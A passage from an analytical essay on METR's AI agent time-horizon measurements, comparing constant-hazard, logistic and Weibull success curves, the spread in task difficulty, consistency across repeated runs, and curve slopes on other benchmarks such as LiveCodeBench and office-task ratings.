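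Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a favourable test case because its ratio is one of the lowest on TH1.0, where the median is 5.3. METR's mistaken penalty inflated the TH1.0 ratios, and the corrected ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet seems to be about 2.8. But the corrected ratio for Claude Opus 4.6 is 10.3, and the three models METR has added since the correction all have ratios of 3.9 or more, so a constant hazard does not fit these models.

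METR's professionals did not fit a constant hazard either, as Ord noticed at the time. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half and more than 20% of those that took 12 hours, where a constant hazard would give a success rate of about 6%.

### Why independent steps give the same ratio to every model

A constant hazard follows if a task consists of many steps, the agent has the same chance of getting each one right, and a single mistake ruins the whole. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, write this as a formula. If p is the accuracy per step, the agent completes n steps with probability p^n, so the number of steps it can complete with success rate s is

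n = ln s / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 3.1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 3.1 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 3.1 |

Dividing the 50% horizon by the 80% horizon cancels ln p, which leaves ln 0.5 / ln 0.8. Halving the hazard doubles the horizon at every success rate, which would explain why the 50% and 80% horizons had the same doubling time in the original data.

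*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to explain why horizons grow exponentially. The horizon is roughly inversely proportional to the error rate per step, which falls as developers use exponentially more computing power. The paper's projections, however, use a logistic curve with a fixed ratio of 5, which independent steps cannot produce. On a task four times as long as the model's 50% horizon, the logistic curve gives a 23% chance of success, while assuming independent steps gives 6%.

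Sinha and colleagues also tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that maps common words to numbers. Each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error.

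Accuracy per turn also got worse as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more wrong answers they planted, the more mistakes the model made at turn 100. Qwen3 models that reason in writing before they answer had the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong.

If errors become more likely as a task goes on, the success curve drops more sharply than under a constant hazard, and the ratio falls below 3.1. Nearly all of METR's ratios are above 3.1, so the mechanism that Sinha and colleagues found cannot be the main influence on METR's curves, although it may still operate within single runs.

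Mathematics problems also give ratios below 3.1. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) tested the exponential curve on 50 problems from Project Euler, a website whose problems require both mathematics and programming. Holmes and Schmitt took the five fastest recorded solving times as the human time and sorted the problems into six groups by that time. They then plotted each model's success rate on a logarithmic scale, where a constant hazard gives a straight line. The line fitted well for most of the 22 model configurations, with a median R² of 0.92. The fit for GPT-5.4 had an R² of 0.994, but the fit for GPT-5.1 had only 0.47.

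This test is biased towards the exponential. Because the logarithm of zero is undefined, Holmes and Schmitt had to leave out any group in which a model solved nothing, and those groups would show a drop sharper than exponential. When they fitted METR's logistic curve to the same problems, GPT-5.4 had a ratio of 3.2, but most other models had ratios between 1.6 and 2.7. Success on these problems seems to fall faster than it would under a constant hazard.

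### Hazards that fall as a task goes on

The Weibull curve, a standard tool of survival analysis, adds a second number, κ, that lets the hazard change over the task:

success = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

With κ = 1 this is the constant-hazard curve. If κ is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has got through the first hour is less likely to fail in the next minute than it was at the start. If κ is above 1, the hazard rises. The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is

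horizon ratio = 3.106^(1/κ)

In this family, κ determines the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons, as β does for the logistic curve. If κ is the same for all models, their 50% and 80% horizons double at the same rate.

| κ | Change in hazard per doubling of human time | Success at twice the 50% horizon | Horizon ratio | Logistic β with the same ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | none | 25% | 3.1 | 1.22 |
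| 0.9 | −7% | 27% | 3.5 | 1.10 |
| 0.8 | −13% | 30% | 4.1 | 0.98 |
| 0.7 | −19% | 32% | 5.0 | 0.86 |
| 0.6 | −24% | 35% | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| 0.37 | −35% | 41% | 21 | 0.45 |

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. The shape parameter κ was below 1 for every model, about 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading ones, and 0.37 for METR's human professionals. Hamilton found no relation between κ and a model's capability. Progress came from changes in the scale parameter, which lower the hazard by the same factor at every point of a task.

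These results led Ord to give up the constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). Ord points out that a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well, so a better fit alone would not have been decisive. Ord was convinced because κ was statistically significantly below 1 for every model. Agents therefore do better than the constant-hazard curve predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

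Hamilton's result supports a common steepness in the sense that κ has no trend, but it does not show that all models have the same κ. The κ range from 0.6 to 0.9 corresponds to ratios from 6.6 down to 3.5, a spread about as wide as that of most models in METR's listing.

Ord was quite sure that Claude Opus 4.5's κ would be closer to the human value, because its 50% horizon was outstanding and its 80% horizon only average. He was puzzled when Hamilton's estimate put it among the other models. A TH1.0 ratio of 10.6 would need a κ of 0.48, while a κ of 0.6 gives a ratio of only 6.6. Ord suspects noise, since there is little data on any one model.

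The change of task suite and METR's penalty may explain most of the discrepancy. On TH1.1, which METR released just before Ord wrote, Opus 4.5 has a ratio of 7.6, equivalent to a κ of 0.56. If removing the penalty lowered this by a quarter, as it did for Opus 4.6, the ratio would be 5.7, or a κ of 0.65. On this reading, the unusual ratio came from METR's first fit on the old suite, and the model's runs were fairly ordinary.

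According to Ord, Hamilton's logistic and Weibull curves fitted about equally well, with a slight advantage for the logistic. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Barry compared the two on task families not used in the fits, and they again performed similarly.

Opus 4.6 still looks unusual on a Weibull curve. Barry's figures imply Weibull horizons of about 11 hours 10 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 8 minutes at 80%, a ratio of nearly 10 (κ = 0.49), compared with 10.3 on the logistic curve. Barry's correction for errors in the human times changes the ratio much more, to 5.5 (κ = 0.66), with horizons of 6 hours 49 minutes and 1 hour 14 minutes.

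### Horizons at 99% success

Curves that agree closely between 20% and 80% success can be far apart at 99%. Every curve in the next table has a 50% horizon of eight hours. The logistic slope of 0.84 is Barry's estimate of the common slope, and the Weibull curve with κ = 0.69 has nearly the same 80% horizon as that logistic curve.

| Curve | 20% horizon | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
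| Constant hazard | 19 h | 2 h 35 min | 73 min | 7 min |
| Logistic, β = 0.84 | 42 h | 92 min | 35 min | 2 min |
| Weibull, κ = 0.69 | 27 h | 93 min | 31 min | 1 min |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 33 h | 73 min | 21 min | 25 s |

For the same 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is 17 times as long under a constant hazard as under a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6, while the 80% horizon is about twice as long. Part of the difference comes from the curves' steepness and part from their shape. The logistic curve and the Weibull curve with κ = 0.69 agree at 50% and 80% success, but their 99% horizons still differ by a factor of 2.

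Ord reports a much larger gap, with the Weibull 99% horizon only a twentieth of the logistic one. With κ = 0.6, a gap that large would require a logistic β of about 1.13, and the two curves' 80% horizons would then differ by a factor of nearly 2. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because it seems more plausible in advance, but concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

Other shapes that Barry tried make the uncertainty even larger. With β = 0.84 and a 50% horizon of eight hours, the 99.5% cap on success rates would reduce the 99% horizon from two minutes to 53 seconds, and a 99% cap would leave no 99% horizon. The Cauchy curve, which has very thick tails, gives almost the same 80% horizon as the logistic curve with the same β, but its 99% horizon is about a trillionth of a second. The Cauchy curve was not among the best at predicting unseen results, but it shows how much any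 99% horizon depends on the choice of formula.

The choice of curve affects how long the 99% horizon is, and therefore when reliable performance arrives, but not how fast the horizon grows, provided the steepness stays the same from model to model. At the 131-day doubling time that METR measured on TH1.1, the 99% horizon would reach any given length 2.2 years after the 50% horizon under a constant hazard, 2.8 years after it on the logistic curve, and 3.7 years after it on the Weibull curve with κ = 0.6.

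### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Exponential, logistic and Weibull curves all assume that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated the relation between human time and difficulty from the data:

log-odds of success = α − β × f(log2 t)

Here α is a model's ability and f is a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty. All 26 models share β and f and differ only in α. If f were a straight line, this would be the logistic fit with a common slope. The estimated f is close to straight at most task lengths but barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task is hardly more difficult for a model than a 3-minute one.

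This curve predicted unseen results better than the common-slope logistic on all twelve scores. Most of the improvement came from models with 50% horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For most individual models, the margin is too small to distinguish from noise.

When the curve has a bend, the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon depends on where the model's horizons fall on the curve. Suppose the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 for each doubling of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where they fall by only 0.1. A model's 80% horizon is the task length at which the log-odds are 1.39 higher than at its 50% horizon.

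| 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Horizon ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 min | 24 s | 5 |
| 8 min | 30 s | 16 |
| 30 min | 38 s | 47 |
| 90 min | 1 min 54 s | 47 |
| 2 h | 8 min | 15 |
| 2 h 30 min | 30 min | 5 |
| 8 h | 1 h 37 min | 5 |

As models improve, the 50% horizon reaches the flat stretch first and grows quickly there, because a small gain in ability is enough to cover much longer tasks. The 80% horizon is still below two minutes, where each doubling takes more ability, so the ratio rises. It stays high until the 80% horizon reaches the flat stretch and grows quickly too. While the 50% horizon grows from 90 minutes to two and a half hours, the 80% horizon grows sixteenfold and the ratio returns to 5. Every model in the example has the same β and follows the same curve, but someone who saw only the first half of the sequence would conclude that newer models were becoming less reliable, and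 someone who saw only the second half would conclude the opposite.

METR's published horizons cannot show these leaps, because METR fits each model with a curve that has no bend. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's 50% horizons follow their ability estimates almost perfectly (R² = 0.996) and their horizon estimates less closely. A bend would still show up weakly in METR's fits, as flatter curves for models whose 50% horizons fall inside the flat stretch.

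The early part of the record roughly fits this pattern. On TH1.0, GPT-3.5 has a 50% horizon of 36 seconds and a ratio of 3.5. The two GPT-4 versions of 2023, with horizons of five and nine minutes, have ratios of 5.5 and 5.9. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and Claude Opus 4, with horizons of about an hour to an hour and a half, have ratios between 3.7 and 4.4. The apparent flattening among OpenAI's models up to late 2025 depended entirely on GPT-3.5, and the bend could explain its steep curve for reasons unrelated to reliability. But the match is loose, since Grok 4 has a longer 50% horizon than o3 and a ratio of 7.1.

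The bend cannot explain the wide ratios of the winter of 2025–26. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6 have 50% horizons above six hours and 80% horizons above 45 minutes. Both horizons lie beyond the flat stretch, so the ratio should have narrowed, but it widened to between 7.2 and 10.3. If all models moved along a single curve, bent or straight, two models with the same 50% horizon would also have the same 80% horizon. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 have 50% horizons eight minutes apart, but their 80% horizons are 90 and 54 minutes, so either their curves differ or the difference is noise.

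Researchers also disagree about how much the relation between human time and difficulty bends. Moss fitted a different statistical model to the TH1.1 data, saw little curvature, and kept a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian have the stronger evidence, because they tested their estimated bend on task families left out of the fit, whereas Moss judged the straight line from a plot of how far each task lay from it.

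Both analyses stop at 30 hours, where TH1.1 ends. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the nearly straight line to continue for longer tasks, and think another flat stretch beyond one day is quite plausible. Such a stretch would widen the ratio for each model whose 50% horizon entered it, even if all models kept the same β.

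## Whether a flat curve means erratic models or tasks of uneven difficulty

A model with an 80% success rate on half-hour tasks may solve each task four times out of five, or it may always solve 80% of the tasks and always fail the rest. METR's fit pools all runs on tasks of a given length, so both cases give the same point on the curve. A flat curve may therefore mean that a model is erratic, or that tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. Repeated runs of the same task help to distinguish the two.

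### Two models with the same curve

Suppose two models each attempt ten tasks at each of three lengths. The erratic model has the same chance of success on every task of a given length, while the consistent model always solves some tasks and always fails the rest.

| Human time | Success rate of both models | Tasks the consistent model always solves | Erratic model's tasks with the same result in all six runs |
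|---|---|---|---|
| 30 min | 80% | 8 of 10 | 26% |
| 2 h | 50% | 5 of 10 | 3% |
| 8 h | 20% | 2 of 10 | 26% |

Both models have a 50% horizon of two hours, an 80% horizon of half an hour and a β of 1. The consistent model gives the same result in all six runs on every task, while the erratic model rarely does.

If the erratic model fails a half-hour task, a second attempt succeeds 80% of the time, so retrying works if someone can recognize a good answer. Retrying never helps the consistent model, but a user who learns which tasks it can do may be able to assign it those tasks without checking the results. METR notes that some tasks, where errors have serious consequences and are hard to spot, need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating. The consistent model meets that standard on eight of the ten half-hour tasks, and the erratic model meets it on none.

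### How uneven difficulty flattens a curve

Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty. In *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (Filan, 2026), the podcaster Daniel Filan points out that people who can solve a simple differential equation may do so in about the time others take to multiply two two-digit numbers by hand. METR's Rein replies that the measure is meant to leave out the expertise a task requires and capture something closer to the number of actions. He says that human time explains a decent amount of the variation in models' successes, but that other properties also matter, such as how messy a task is, although people disagree about which tasks are messy.

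The next table shows how such differences change a curve. It assumes a model whose odds of success fall fourfold each time the difficulty of a task doubles, which is a β of 2. Tasks of each length are split equally into three groups. One group is as hard as its length suggests, one is as hard as tasks several times longer, and one is as hard as tasks several times shorter.

| Spread in difficulty | Success on 30-min tasks | Success on 2-h tasks | Success on 8-h tasks | 80% horizon | Horizon ratio |
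|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 50% | 6% | 60 min | 2.0 |
| Fourfold shorter or longer | 81% | 50% | 19% | 32 min | 3.8 |
| Tenfold shorter or longer | 69% | 50% | 31% | 14 min | 8.4 |

The model is the same in all three rows, and only the tasks differ. The 50% horizon stays at two hours because the easier and harder tasks balance out. The 80% horizon shrinks because the harder tasks lower the average success rate, while success on the easier ones can't rise much above the 94% that the model already achieves. Errors in the human completion times have the same effect.

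### How often repeated runs agree

METR breaks down GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes its 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The model solved about a third of the tasks in all six runs, failed about a third in all six, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had a 50% chance of success, only 3% would give the same result in all six runs.

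If GPT-5 solves the mixed tasks half the time, about two thirds of the variance in its results comes from differences between tasks and one third from differences between runs of the same task. But this estimate rests on very few tasks. *How to game the metr plot* points out that the original suite has only 14 tasks between one and four hours, so each third of the tasks contains at most four or five. The runs also make models look more consistent than they are, because a model that solves a task 90% of the time will get six successes in a row about half the time.

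Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models and all 228 tasks. If runs were independent and succeeded at the rate the common-slope curve gives for each task length, about 60% of the sets of runs would be unanimous (all successes or all failures), because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given model. In the data, 83% were unanimous and 17% were mixed, less than half the predicted share of mixed results.

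The statistical model has three sources of agreement between runs. Some tasks are harder for every AI model than their length suggests, and tasks in the same family tend to be unusually hard or easy together. An AI model can also be particularly good or bad at one task, so its runs on that task agree more than the task's difficulty and the AI model's overall ability would explain.

One of Barry's alternative fits for METR lets a task's success probability vary slightly around the curve. METR set the variance at a tenth of the maximum possible, equivalent to a correlation of 0.1 between runs of a task. At that setting, only about 9% of tasks at the 50% horizon would have the same result in all six runs. GPT-5's results imply a correlation of roughly 0.7, so Barry's fit assumed far less agreement between runs than GPT-5 showed.

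According to Cotra, TH1.1 has 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people longer than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved four of them reliably and ten some of the time, and never solved the other five. It therefore had mixed results on about half of the tasks, compared with a third for GPT-5 around its own horizon. With so few tasks, the difference could be due to chance.

Agents look less consistent in other research. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into the same three groups: solved in every run, in some runs or in none. It measures reliability by pass^k, the probability that k runs of a task all succeed. Researchers at Princeton compared pass^k with pass@k, which normally means the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. They found a substantial gap between the two for every model and concluded that agents that can solve a task often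 fail when they try it again. Their agents also chose similar types of action in each run but took them in different orders. The gap shows that some tasks give mixed results, but it doesn't measure how much those tasks contribute to the slope of a success curve.

### Typical and marginal horizons

*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, the post by Moss, fits a statistical model that allows for uneven tasks. It comes from item response theory:

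log-odds of success = discrimination × (ability of the model − difficulty of the task)

Each AI model has an ability, and each task has a difficulty and a discrimination, which measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. A task's difficulty is a linear function of log human time plus a random deviation, so two tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. METR's fit instead treats tasks of equal length as equally hard.

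Moss estimates that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long, and that a task two standard deviations harder is as hard as an average one about 23 times as long. A two-hour task could thus be as hard for a model as an average nine-hour or 46-hour one.

With that much variation, there are two kinds of 80% horizon:

- The typical horizon is the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for that length.
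- The marginal horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time on a task picked at random from those of that length.

In the last table, the typical 80% horizon is 60 minutes in every row, while the marginal 80% horizon falls from 60 minutes to 14. The typical and marginal 50% horizons are equal. Moss considers the marginal horizon the one that matters in practice, because users don't know in advance whether a task is unusually hard.

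For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimates a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 48 seconds. METR's original figure was about 15 minutes. The post argued that METR's numbers apply to typical tasks and overstate what models can do at 80% success by about a factor of ten.

In the comments, Thomas Kwa of METR replied that METR's method comes closer to measuring the marginal horizon. The regression uses every run on every task of a given length, including the unusually hard ones, and METR has no estimate of average difficulty from which to calculate a typical horizon. Barry agreed, and added that when a fit ignores differences in difficulty, they still affect the shape of its curve. Moss withdrew the claim that METR measures the typical horizon, but doubted that a fit can produce the marginal one without explicitly averaging over difficulty.

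Kwa and Barry have the better argument. In the example with a tenfold spread in difficulty, the model solves 94% of half-hour tasks of average difficulty and 69% of all half-hour tasks. A regression on pass-fail results would reflect the 69%. It could still get the 80% horizon somewhat wrong, because the average of several logistic curves is not exactly logistic. But Nguyen and Fithian average over difficulty explicitly, and for the strongest models their curve is nearly the same as the plain logistic fit.

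Moss's short marginal horizons are also hard to reconcile with the post's reported spread in difficulty. If one standard deviation is a factor of 4.7 and the 50% horizon is between 45 minutes and two hours, a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes corresponds to a marginal one of roughly 10 to 14 minutes. That is close to METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are 15 minutes on TH1.0 and 10 on TH1.1, but more than ten times Moss's figure of 0.8 minutes. Differences in discrimination might lower the marginal horizon further, but Moss attributes the gap entirely to the spread in difficulty.

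Kwa was puzzled by the same discrepancy for a newer model, apparently Claude Opus 4.5. Kwa read Moss's plots as giving a typical 80% horizon of about 110 minutes and a marginal one of 5 minutes, compared with METR's 42 minutes.

Barry also tries to estimate the marginal horizon, using a Bayesian analysis that gave recent leading models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Barry suspects that Moss's horizons are shorter because Moss, unlike Barry, mixes tasks that METR timed with tasks whose lengths researchers only estimated. Errors in the estimates then look like differences in difficulty. Barry had heard that only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of 3 of the measured times. Moss accepted that this would explain shorter marginal horizons, and said that current 80% horizons depend largely on prior assumptions.

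Kwa thinks that removing the errors in human times would make METR's curves steeper and lengthen the 80% horizons, bringing them closer to the true marginal values. Removing the differences in difficulty as well would lengthen them further, to the typical values, but Kwa would correct only for the errors.

If Moss's estimate of the spread is right, the spread alone explains much of the usual gap between the horizons. A model that gave the same result in every run of a task would still have a horizon ratio of about 3.7, compared with a median of 5.3 on TH1.0. Part of that 3.7 reflects errors in the recorded human times, which Moss treats as exact.

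### What a horizon curve can reveal about failure within a task

Ord and Hamilton inferred from Weibull curves with a shape parameter below 1 that an agent becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on. Zhao shows that this doesn't follow, because a mixture of tasks with different constant hazards can give the same curve.

Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and eight hours on the other half. The hazard is constant within every task, so each half alone would have a horizon ratio of 3.1. Together they give a 50% horizon of about 91 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 20 minutes, a ratio of 4.5. Among short tasks, most failures come from the half on which the agent fails quickly. Among tasks of several hours, it fails almost every task in that half, so nearly all its successes come from the other half. The curve therefore flattens as if the agent were becoming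 more reliable. As Zhao notes, Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the original half-life paper.

Zhao proves that every logistic curve with a β of 1 or less is a mixture of constant-hazard curves. Since the horizon ratio is 4^(1/β), this covers any model whose 50% horizon is at least four times its 80% horizon. Of the 18 models in METR's TH1.1 figures, 17 have a ratio of at least four, and Gemini 3.1 Pro is just below that, at 3.9. A curve with a β above 1 cannot be such a mixture, because its hazard rises at first.

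The result extends to hazards that change within a task. The hazard within a single task falls if its Weibull shape k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. Zhao shows that if the spread of task difficulty is the same at every length, however wide it is, a logistic curve with slope β is compatible with every k from β upwards. A β of 0.8 could therefore come from tasks with a falling, constant or rising hazard. The high ratios on METR's suite do not rule out the worsening accuracy that Sinha and colleagues observed over long runs.

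### Using repeated runs to narrow it down

A success curve can be flat because the curve for each task is flat or because tasks differ widely in difficulty. Repeated runs of the same tasks show how large the differences between tasks are, and the rest of the flatness comes from the curves for individual tasks. If runs of the same task nearly always agree, differences between tasks account for most of the flatness, and the curve for any single task must be steep.

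In Zhao's model, requiring two successes in a row shifts the success curve left by 1/k doublings of human time without changing its shape. Requiring four in a row shifts it left by 2/k doublings, so the 50% horizon is 4^(1/k) times shorter than for a single success. The three values of k in the table all produce the same single-run curve, with β = 0.8.

| k | Hazard within a task | Two successes out of two, at the single-run 50% horizon | Reduction in the 50% horizon if two runs must succeed | Reduction if four must succeed |
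|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | falls | 33% | 2.4-fold | 5.7-fold |
| 1 | constant | 36% | 2-fold | 4-fold |
| 2 | rises | 43% | 1.4-fold | 2-fold |

Zhao estimated 1/k from METR's public runs. The hazard rises within a task if 1/k is below 1 and falls if it is above 1. None of the 95% intervals in the main analyses lay entirely above 1, so the runs provide no evidence that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Zhao stresses that this does not prove the opposite.

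For the leading models (those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes in Zhao's refit), many intervals lay entirely below 1. The next table gives the counts.

| Runs and tasks used | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 models | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks that METR timed | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated times | not available | 0 of 6 |

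The evidence for a rising hazard is fairly consistent on TH1.0. On TH1.1, that evidence disappears when the timed and estimated tasks are analysed separately. The median 1/k across all models on TH1.1 is 0.66 for all tasks, 0.78 for timed tasks and 0.98 for estimated ones. Zhao suspects that the human times contain errors or that the mix of tasks changes with task length, but could not confirm either.

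The method also relies on assumptions that METR's data cannot verify:

- Runs of the same task must be independent once its difficulty is fixed. Faults that affect all runs launched together would make them agree too often and push 1/k down. Comparing runs from different batches guards against this, and Zhao found no clear sign of extra agreement within batches, though the test would often miss a modest amount.
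- The spread in difficulty must be the same at every task length.
- The choice of which tasks to rerun must not depend on the results in a way that changes with task length. In one of Zhao's examples, rerunning the harder long tasks more often turns a true 1/k of 1 into 1.14.
- The single-run curve must be logistic. Zhao tried a method without that assumption, but its intervals were too wide to be informative.
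- To interpret k as a change in hazard during a task, one must also assume that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer one. METR's tasks come in one length each, so nobody can check this with the existing data.

Without the last assumption, a k above 1 means only that difficulty for the agent grows faster than human time. Zhao therefore suggests that errors may compound as a task goes on, or that a task that takes a person twice as long may be more than twice as hard for the agent.

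### Four successes in a row

In October 2026, Merlet Echavarría fitted success curves to the same METR runs, counting a task as solved only if four runs all succeeded. Zhao reports that this shortened the 50% horizon by a factor of 2.33 on TH1.0 and 2.39 on TH1.1, as a geometric average over models. At these ratios, a model with a single-run horizon of two hours would have a horizon of about 51 minutes for four successes in a row.

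A perfectly consistent model would have the same 50% horizon whether it had to succeed once or four times in a row. For a purely erratic model, a 50% chance of four successes in a row requires a single-run success rate of 84%, which shortens the horizon 7.3-fold on a logistic curve with the common slope of about 0.84. The measured reduction lies between these two cases, somewhat closer to the consistent model.

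The same slope gives the two-hour model a 67% success rate on 51-minute tasks. If all such tasks were equally hard, it would succeed four times in a row on only 20% of them. The measured rate of four straight successes is about 50%, so roughly three quarters of its single-run successes are on tasks it would solve four times in a row.

Merlet Echavarría interprets the reduction as a gap in reliability. In Zhao's model, the same reduction implies a 1/k of 0.61 to 0.63, which again suggests a rising hazard, although the two analyses use different selections of runs.

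### What a change in slope could mean

If newer models' curves were flatter because the models had become more erratic, their repeated runs should agree less often. Zhao's estimates for the leading models on TH1.1 allow a rough check. The last two columns of the table are calculated from Zhao's β and k for each model. At the 50% horizon, a purely erratic model would succeed twice in a row 25% of the time, and a perfectly consistent one 50% of the time.

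| Model | Horizon ratio in Zhao's refit | Reduction in the 50% horizon if four runs must succeed | Two successes out of two, at the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 4.6 | 2.0-fold | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.9 | 2.8-fold | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4.3 | 2.2-fold | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 5.7 | 1.9-fold | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.0 | 2.0-fold | 42% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 5.0 | 2.0-fold | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.6 | 1.6-fold | 45% |
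| GPT-5.2 | 8.0 | 1.9-fold | 45% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 7.4 | 2.1-fold | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.8 | 2.1-fold | 44% |

The horizon ratio of Opus 4.6 is more than twice that of o3, but requiring four successes shortens the two models' horizons by nearly the same factor. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex also have much flatter curves than o3 but are no less consistent. On these estimates, curves flattened in the winter of 2025–26 because success depended more on which task a model got, not because the models became more erratic.

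The intervals are wide, however. For Opus 4.6, 1/k could be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.93, which means a reduction of 1.5-fold to 3.6-fold. Cotra's count of the longest tasks also suggests more erratic results than this table does. With Zhao's best estimate, about three quarters of tasks near the model's 50% horizon should give the same result in all six runs, but only nine of Cotra's 19 did. At the upper end of Zhao's interval, the expected share is 57%, and a sample of 19 tasks is too small to rule that out. Zhao also assumes that the spread in difficulty is the same for long and short tasks, which may be wrong.

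More variation between tasks can have two causes. The model's abilities may have become more uneven, so that it does very well on some kinds of long task and poorly on others. Opus 4.6, for example, solved the RE-Bench problems in nearly every run but failed some other long tasks every time. Alternatively, the recorded lengths of the tasks near the model's horizon may be less accurate, as is likely for the longest ones. Repeated runs cannot distinguish these causes, since a model will also consistently fail a hard task whose length METR has underestimated. A steeper curve is also ambiguous. Gemini 3.1 Pro's low ratio could mean that its runs are less or more consistent than other models', or that human time predicts its successes better.

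Zhao proposes testing agents repeatedly on the same task at several lengths, for example by having them complete only the first part of a long task. That would show directly whether the risk of failure rises as a task goes on. Researchers could also plant errors along the way to see whether agents recover.

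## Slopes measured on other kinds of work

The steepness of a success curve depends partly on how well human time predicts difficulty, which varies by kind of work. Competitive programming problems give curves about twice as steep as METR's software tasks, while ordinary office work gives curves so flat that a time horizon means very little. Only a few of the data sets cover enough models to test whether the slope is changing.

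### METR's comparison of domains

In its July 2025 comparison, METR estimated time horizons from the published scores of nine benchmarks, using the logistic curve with an extra term for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Where scores were available for individual tasks or for groups of easy, medium and hard tasks, METR fitted both a horizon and a slope for each model. For benchmarks with only an overall score, it set the slope b to 0.6 for every model and searched for the 50% horizon that would produce that score.

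With b fixed at 0.6, the 80% horizon is always one fifth of the 50% horizon. Any trend in 80% horizons from these benchmarks would therefore match the 50% trend, even if the models' true slopes were changing.

A wrong slope also distorts the horizon estimates. Suppose every task in a benchmark takes a person 20 minutes and the true slope b is 1.4.

| Overall score | Horizon | With b assumed to be 0.6 | With the true b of 1.4 |
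|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 20 min | 20 min |
| 50% | 80% | 4 min | 10 min |
| 90% | 50% | 4 h 13 min | 59 min |
| 90% | 80% | 51 min | 30 min |

The estimate is good when the horizon's success rate is close to the model's score, and gets worse as the gap between them grows. As the score rises from 50% to 90%, the 50% horizon triples, but the estimate based on the assumed slope grows nearly thirteenfold.

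METR found this error when it tested the assumption on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. The method converted the high score of OpenAI's o4-mini into a much longer horizon than the full fit gave. METR had estimated that the hard problems take people five times as long as the easy ones, but the ratio would have to be about 40 for the slope to match that of its software suite. LiveCodeBench curves are therefore about 2.3 times as steep as the software suite's, with a b of roughly 1.4 and a horizon ratio of about 2. These figures depend on human times that are only a rule of thumb.

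METR also compared the slopes of weak and strong models and found them about the same at every ability level on the software suite, LiveCodeBench and a mathematics contest. The strongest models had flatter curves on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Video-MME, a set of questions about videos. Both benchmarks were close to saturation, and the best models did only slightly worse on long items than on short ones. METR suggests that wrong answer labels may explain one flat curve on GPQA Diamond, since they would cap every strong model's score as faulty tasks do.

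METR excluded benchmarks where most models have a slope b below 0.25. This removed Video-MME, where Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If typical lengths in those groups are one minute and 42 minutes, b is about 0.14. METR also left out individual models with a b below 0.25 on the benchmarks it kept. The rule is reasonable for estimating 50% horizons, but it removes the flattest curves, so METR's trend charts cannot show whether curves are flattening.

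### Worker ratings of office tasks

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, had workers judge AI output on tasks from their own occupations, taken from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what each occupation does. GPT-4 picked out 11,768 of 18,786 tasks as ones where a language model might save at least a tenth of the time, and GPT-5 wrote short, self-contained examples of them. The examples were answered in at most 700 words by 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025.

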